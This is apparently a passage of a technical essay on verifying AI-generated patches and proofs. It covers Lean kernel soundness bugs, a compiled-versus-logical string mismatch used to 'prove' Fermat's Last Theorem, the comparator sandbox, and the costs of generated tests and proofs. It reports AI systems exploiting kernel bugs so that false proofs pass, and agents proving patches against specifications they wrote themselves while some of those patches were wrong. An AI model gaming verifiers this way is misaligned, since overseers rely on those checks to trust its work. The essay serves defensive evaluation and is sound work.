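The last fault also affects the official kernel, because the kernel runs on Lean's runtime. An attacker could corrupt the kernel's memory and make it accept a contradiction.

Brossard quotes de Moura's comment on issue 14576: "This is going to keep happening." De Moura's reason is that AI systems are very good at exploiting kernel bugs. In February, de Moura had written that a proof "cannot be gamed", but that is true only if the kernel is sound and the theorem states the right property. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. The run of discoveries in 2026 probably came from more thorough searching rather than a sudden decline in the quality of Lean's kernel.

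### What independent kernels add

If a proof must pass several kernels, a false one is accepted only if it passes all of them. Adding a kernel can therefore only reduce the set of accepted proofs, just as adding tests can only reduce the set of accepted patches.

Kumar's proof passed both the official kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda because each had a different bug. The official kernel didn't check the invalid expression. The old nanoda did, but it didn't check a type name inside the expression. Its developers had fixed that bug a week before Gopinathan's report. An attacker who knows one bug in each kernel can sometimes combine them in a single proof, so users need current versions of both. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

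A second kernel also helps less if its authors copied the design of the first. For example, lean4lean had the same fault as the official kernel in issue 14576. Lean (2026) describes lean4lean as a direct derivative of the official kernel that probably shares some of its bugs. But lean4lean apparently lacked the faulty proposition test, which nanoda let through, so even a derived kernel can catch something that a more independent one misses.

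The manual from Lean now puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones. After the behaviour that Philipp and Spiwack saw, this seems sensible. It recommends comparator, which works as follows:

1. Someone trustworthy writes a file with the definitions and the theorems to prove, but no proofs.
2. Comparator builds the agent's solution in a sandbox, so that code in the solution can't tamper with the checks.
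3. It confirms that the solution proves exactly the same theorems and uses only permitted axioms.
4. It sends the proofs to the chosen kernels, all of which must accept them.

The third step would catch both an altered specification and a lemma that the agent had assumed as an axiom. The fourth step uses several kernels at its strictest setting. Lean now comes with five: the official kernel, nanoda, the partly verified lean4lean, and the verified kernels con-leche and con-ron.

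The manual still lists several assumptions: comparator and its sandbox work, no single proof can exploit bugs in all the kernels, and the theorems in the trusted file mean what their author thinks they mean. The LessWrong post *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug* announces a bet on whether, within a year, someone will publish a flawed AI-generated proof that passes comparator, and experienced Lean programmers will take at least 48 hours to find the flaw, whether it is in Lean or in the theorem statement.

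### Compiled code that differs from the proved code

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a fault outside Lean's kernel, which the security company found while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Lean has two versions of some functions, a logical definition for proofs and a faster one for compiled programs. When a function that extracts part of a string was given an astronomically large starting position, its logical version returned an empty string, while its compiled version returned the whole string.

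Lean allows a proof to use the result of compiled code. A user can therefore prove from the logical definition that the piece is empty, prove from the compiled code that it isn't, and derive any theorem from the contradiction. Trail of Bits used this to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

This false proof is easy to detect, because Lean lists the compiled calculation as an extra axiom. The grader in the Vero study rejected GPT-5.5's base58 proofs for relying on compiled code. Lean's developers merged a fix for a related memory problem about three hours after the report, but the two versions of the function still gave different results until another fix five days later. Irving (2025) had shown a similar fault in October 2025, in which the same 64-bit number was 1 in compiled code and 2⁶⁴ − 1 in the kernel. The fix for that fault took less than five hours to write, but users waited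 about two weeks for a release candidate that included it.

This kind of disagreement can also affect a verified program whose proof never uses compiled code. A theorem about a program that cuts up strings would be true of the logical definition, and Lean would list no extra axiom, but the compiled program could still return the wrong string. Checking the proof with additional kernels wouldn't reveal the error, because kernels don't check the compiled program.

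The same gap exists in SPARK. GNATprove checks the source code, but secunet's software runs as machine code produced by an unverified compiler. Known-answer tests and exchanges with OpenSSH run the compiled program, so they can catch a compiler fault if one of their inputs triggers it.

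## What do these checks cost, and when are they worth it?

Generated tests and proofs both use computing time, and someone usually has to review the results. Published prices often leave out the reviewer's time, which can easily cost more than the computing.

### Generated tests

SWE-ABS costs $2.50 in model fees per SWE-bench task, and UTBoost costs $1.60. Yu and colleagues nevertheless describe SWE-ABS as 16 times more cost-efficient, because they count the cost per strengthened task, meaning a task where the new tests reject at least one patch that used to pass. They divide each method's spending on all 500 tasks by its number of strengthened tasks:

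$1,250 / 251 = $4.98 for SWE-ABS

$800 / 10 = $80.00 for UTBoost

The cost per task depends heavily on which patches are tested. UTBoost's 10 tasks come from patches by the top agents of 2025. With the 26 tasks from UTBoost's own study, which used earlier agents, the cost would be about $31 per task.

None of these figures includes the researchers' time. Yu and colleagues manually inspected the SWE-ABS tests for all 500 tasks. If each inspection took only five minutes and a reviewer cost $60 an hour, the inspections alone would cost $2,500, twice as much as the model.

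Reusing tests lowers their cost per patch. SWE-ABS takes an average of 18.5 minutes per task, with about a fifth of that spent running tests and most of the rest writing tests and mutants. Yu and colleagues used the finished tests on 11,041 patches, which brought the cost down to 11 cents per patch. A team with only one patch per issue would pay the full $2.50 for each patch. It would also need another source of expected results, because SWE-ABS relies on the developers' own fix.

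The AtCoder audit also saves money by reusing each set of inputs on many submissions. By comparison, Xie and colleagues cite a UOJ-Bench estimate of $100,000 a year for attacking accepted contest programs one at a time.

### Does running code during a repair repay its cost?

Agents also spend a lot on their own tests. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 8.8 test runs per task across 7,745 recorded repair attempts. The researchers then gave agents the same 200 SWE-bench tasks with different limits on running code. Under the strictest limit, they told agents not to run project tests or scripts and didn't install the project's dependencies.

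These are the results for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, on 100 tasks from each benchmark:

| Agent and benchmark | Resolved with the ban | Resolved without the ban | Tokens saved by the ban | Time saved by the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 63% | 64% | 56% | 48% |
| Claude Code, Verified | 64% | 67% | 62% | 54% |
| Codex, Lite | 74% | 73% | 14% | 8% |
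| Codex, Verified | 73% | 75% | 1% | None |

The ban on running code lowered the resolve rate by an average of 1.25 percentage points, which isn't statistically significant. But the experiment was too small to show that running code makes no difference. In 21 of the 400 pairs of runs, the agent resolved the task only when it could run code, and in 16 only when it couldn't. If we treat the pairs as independent, the ban's true effect could be anything from a loss of about four points to a gain of about two.

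The large percentage savings can also be misleading. On Verified, Claude Code used about 104,000 more tokens and 11 more minutes per task when it could run code. If the three-point difference is real, each additional resolved issue took about 3.5 million tokens and six hours of machine time. That could still be cheaper than having a developer fix the issue.

Lin and colleagues give a better reason to doubt the value of these runs. They looked at tasks that an agent failed both with and without the ban. Claude Code had tested its edited code on 80 of these tasks, and at least one test run passed on 65 of them. Codex had tested its edited code on 52, and at least one run passed on all of them. Xu and Wu similarly found that nearly half of an agent's passing checks would also have passed on the faulty code. Agents seem to run many tests that can't reveal their mistakes, so a team could save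 money by choosing better tests instead of banning all test runs.

Token counts leave out the cost of maintaining a working environment for a project's tests, with the right language version and dependencies. A company with hundreds of repositories may spend more on this than on the tests themselves. A ban avoids this cost only if no second check runs the code, so a team that uses adversarial tests still has to pay it.

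### Supervising agents that write proofs

Philipp reports that three modules of secunet's security software (ML-KEM, FrodoKEM and an SSH prototype) took about 16 hours of human supervision and €150 in model fees. The supervisor gave general directions, chose between the agent's proposals and reviewed the results, but wrote no code or proofs. At an assumed €80 an hour, the supervision would cost €1,280, more than eight times the model fees.

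Philipp estimates, from FrodoKEM alone, that agents reduced the human work by a factor of 20 to 40. A junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, to write and verify a comparable version by hand. The agent's version took about six hours of supervision, a reduction by a factor of 40. Philipp lowers this to 20 to allow for reviewing the work and preparing the agent's instructions, which implies about 12 hours in total.

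Philipp calls the comparison illustrative, but the paper's abstract applies it to the whole collection. One developer and one module are very weak evidence for such a general claim. Also, both FrodoKEM proofs cover only run-time errors, and the saving could be quite different for a proof that the code computes the right result.

Writing proofs by hand has long taken a lot of work. *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification* (Bayazıt, Li and Si, 2025) cites a project that verified containers, a library of data structures for the programming language Haskell. The project needed 8.9 lines of proof for every line of code, and a single theorem about inserting a number into a set took 42 lines. Lines of proof don't translate directly into hours, but the ratio helps explain why few teams verified ordinary software.

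### Running the verifier

Checking a finished proof is usually quick. Ma and colleagues report these times for the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks in SWE-Proof:

| Verifier | Mean time per task | Slowest task |
|---|---|---|
| Nagini | 25.8 seconds | 4.8 minutes |
| Velvet | 6.0 seconds | 34 seconds |
| Lean | 10.5 seconds | 85 seconds |

A full run on secunet's much larger collection takes hours.

Testing whether a specification is any good takes much longer than checking the final proofs. For SWE-Proof and its extension to SWE-bench Pro, Ma and colleagues spent 8.4 hours of verifier time on the final proofs and another 87 hours testing whether the specifications accepted correct programs and rejected wrong ones. Neither figure includes the verifier runs that agents made while drafting the specifications.

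An agent that writes its own specification and proof also uses more tokens. These are the averages for Claude Opus 4.8 with Nagini, over four runs of all 500 tasks:

| Help for the agent | Input tokens per task | Input tokens per resolved issue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200,000 | 235,000 |
| Location of the fix | 140,000 | 152,000 |
| Verifier; agent writes its own specification | 438,000 | 517,000 |
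| Correct specification, location and verifier | 376,000 | 389,000 |

Having the agent write a specification more than doubled token use without raising the resolve rate. Ma and colleagues point out that supplying a correct specification uses fewer tokens than having the agent write one. But their figures leave out the effort of producing that specification, which was most of the work.

Agents reached the 250-step limit in only 25 of the study's 53,500 runs, so a higher limit would have made little difference to the results. Some runs were still very slow. When agents had to write a specification and matching code but no patch, the typical run spent 38 seconds in the verifier, but one spent more than four hours.

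### Discarded patches and human review

If a check rejects a correct patch, the team has to pay for another attempt or find out that the check was wrong. One more attempt may cost little, since it uses about 200,000 input tokens on SWE-bench Verified. But if the test checks for a detail that the issue doesn't require, it may reject the next correct patch for the same reason. The agent could then keep trying until it guessed that detail or a developer read the test. The cost of a false rejection therefore includes some of a developer's paid time.

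Specifications also need human review, because the verifier can't check whether they match the request. The average Nagini file in SWE-Proof has about 29 lines of specification, while the median fix adds four lines of code. For a one-line fix like the one in Django 11179, reviewing the specification could easily take longer than reviewing the patch.

Ma and colleagues write that re-deriving all their specifications and proofs by hand would be impractical, which is understandable for a benchmark with hundreds of tasks. But for a single important component, a few hours of expert review may be a small part of the total work.

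### Keeping proofs up to date

A proof may need repair when the code changes. If the intended behaviour stays the same, the specification usually can too, and an agent only has to find a new proof, which the verifier can check without another human review. If the intended behaviour changes, someone has to revise the specification and review it again.

New versions of the verifier can also break old proofs. Bayazıt and colleagues had to use a 2019 version of the proof assistant Rocq for part of their study, because most of the code in hs-to-coq, the project behind the Haskell proofs, doesn't work with later versions. They didn't measure how much work updating it would take. Agents may have made such repairs much easier since then, but a team still has to run the new proofs and check that the theorems haven't changed.

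In SWE-Proof, an old proof can also pass when it no longer applies. The verifier checks a formal version of the code, so it won't detect an edit made only to the Python. It also won't detect a change to an existing function that the proof describes with an axiom. For example, if the behavior of Django's deletion function changed, the Nagini proof for task 11179 would still pass, even though its axiom might be false.

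To guard against this, Ma and colleagues publish programs that test the axioms against the real functions. To maintain the proof, a team would also have to maintain these programs and the tests that compare the formal version with the Python, and rerun them all after each relevant change.

### A rule for deciding

Suppose that a team already accepts patches that pass its usual tests, and is considering another check. Six quantities matter:

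- **q** is the share of accepted patches that are wrong.
- **d** is the share of those wrong patches that the new check would catch.
- **f** is the share of correct patches that it would reject.
- **L** is the loss from a wrong patch, minus the cost of replacing the patch if the check catches it.
- **R** is the cost of rejecting a correct patch.
- **c** is the cost of performing the check on one patch.

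The check pays for itself on average if

q·d·L > (1 − q)·f·R + c.

The left side is the expected saving from catching wrong patches. The right side is the expected cost of rejecting correct ones, plus the cost of the check.

Even a perfect check can't save more than q·L per patch. A check that catches no wrong patches isn't worth paying for, and proving code against the agent's own specification can come close to this. In one SWE-Proof experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 was given the location of the fix and had to prove its code against a specification it wrote itself. All 1,500 submissions across the three verifiers had accepted proofs, but 128 of the patches failed the hidden tests.

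The proofs might have helped the agent correct some mistakes, but because every submission had one, they couldn't be used to separate good patches from bad ones.

The two examples below use the rule for an ordinary bug fix and a cryptographic routine. The inputs are assumptions, including the costs of errors:

| | Bug fix, with generated tests | Cryptographic routine, with a proof |
|---|---|---|
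| Accepted patches that are wrong (q) | 10% | 5% |
| Wrong patches caught (d) | 74% | 30% |
| Correct patches rejected (f) | 24% | 20% |
| Loss from a wrong patch (L) | $500 | $200,000 |
| Cost of a false rejection (R) | $30 | $500 |
| Cost of the check (c) | $2.50 | $1,000 |
| **Expected saving** | **$37** | **$3,000** |
| **Expected cost** | **$9** | **$1,095** |

### An ordinary bug fix

The values of d and f for the bug fix are rounded from Claude Opus 4.8's results on SWEPatchTest, and the $2.50 comes from SWE-ABS. With these inputs, the tests save about $28 per patch. They would probably catch a smaller share of the wrong patches that have already passed a good test suite, since the remaining errors tend to be subtle, but catching only 18% of those patches would still cover the tests' cost.

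The cost of false rejections matters more than the price of the tests. The $30 estimate for R is based on a developer recognising a bad test in about 20 minutes. If this took two hours at $100 an hour, R would be $200 and the expected cost would rise to about $46, which is more than the tests save.

If agents improve and the other inputs stay the same, the check costs more than it saves once fewer than about 2.6% of accepted patches are wrong. At that point, the team would be spending most of the money on false alarms.

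A proof would be hard to justify for this bug fix. With q at 10% and L at $500, even a perfect proof would save at most $50 on average, which pays for half an hour of a reviewer's time at $100 an hour. To break even, writing the specification, reviewing it and producing the proof would have to cost no more than $50 in total.

### A cryptographic routine

A wrong cryptographic routine can expose the data of everyone who uses it, so the example assumes a much larger loss. The $1,000 cost covers about five hours of supervision, as in secunet's project, and roughly four more to compare the specification with the published standard. This probably overstates the cost of the check, because secunet's supervision also included writing the code.

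The assumed detection rate of 30% is low because many of secunet's proofs rule out only run-time errors, but the proof is worth doing if it catches at least 11% of wrong versions.

But known-answer tests are much cheaper. Suppose they cost $5 to run, catch 60% of wrong versions and never reject a correct one. They then save $6,000 on average, so the team should run them first.

The proof now has fewer errors left to find. Among versions that pass the known-answer tests, the share that are wrong is

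(0.05 × 0.4) / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.4) = 2.1%.

If the proof catches 30% of the errors that remain after the tests, it saves about $1,240 and costs about $1,100, so it barely pays for itself. If it mostly finds the same errors as the tests, it catches less than 30% of the remaining ones and isn't worth buying. If it finds errors that the tests tend to miss, such as an overflow on a rare input, it may be worth much more.

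A more complete specification could also change the result. If proving that the routine computes the right output would catch 90% of the remaining errors, the expected saving would rise to about $3,710. The team could then spend nearly $2,500 more on this proof than on one that covers only run-time errors. At $100 an hour, that would pay for about 25 more hours of work on the specification and proof.
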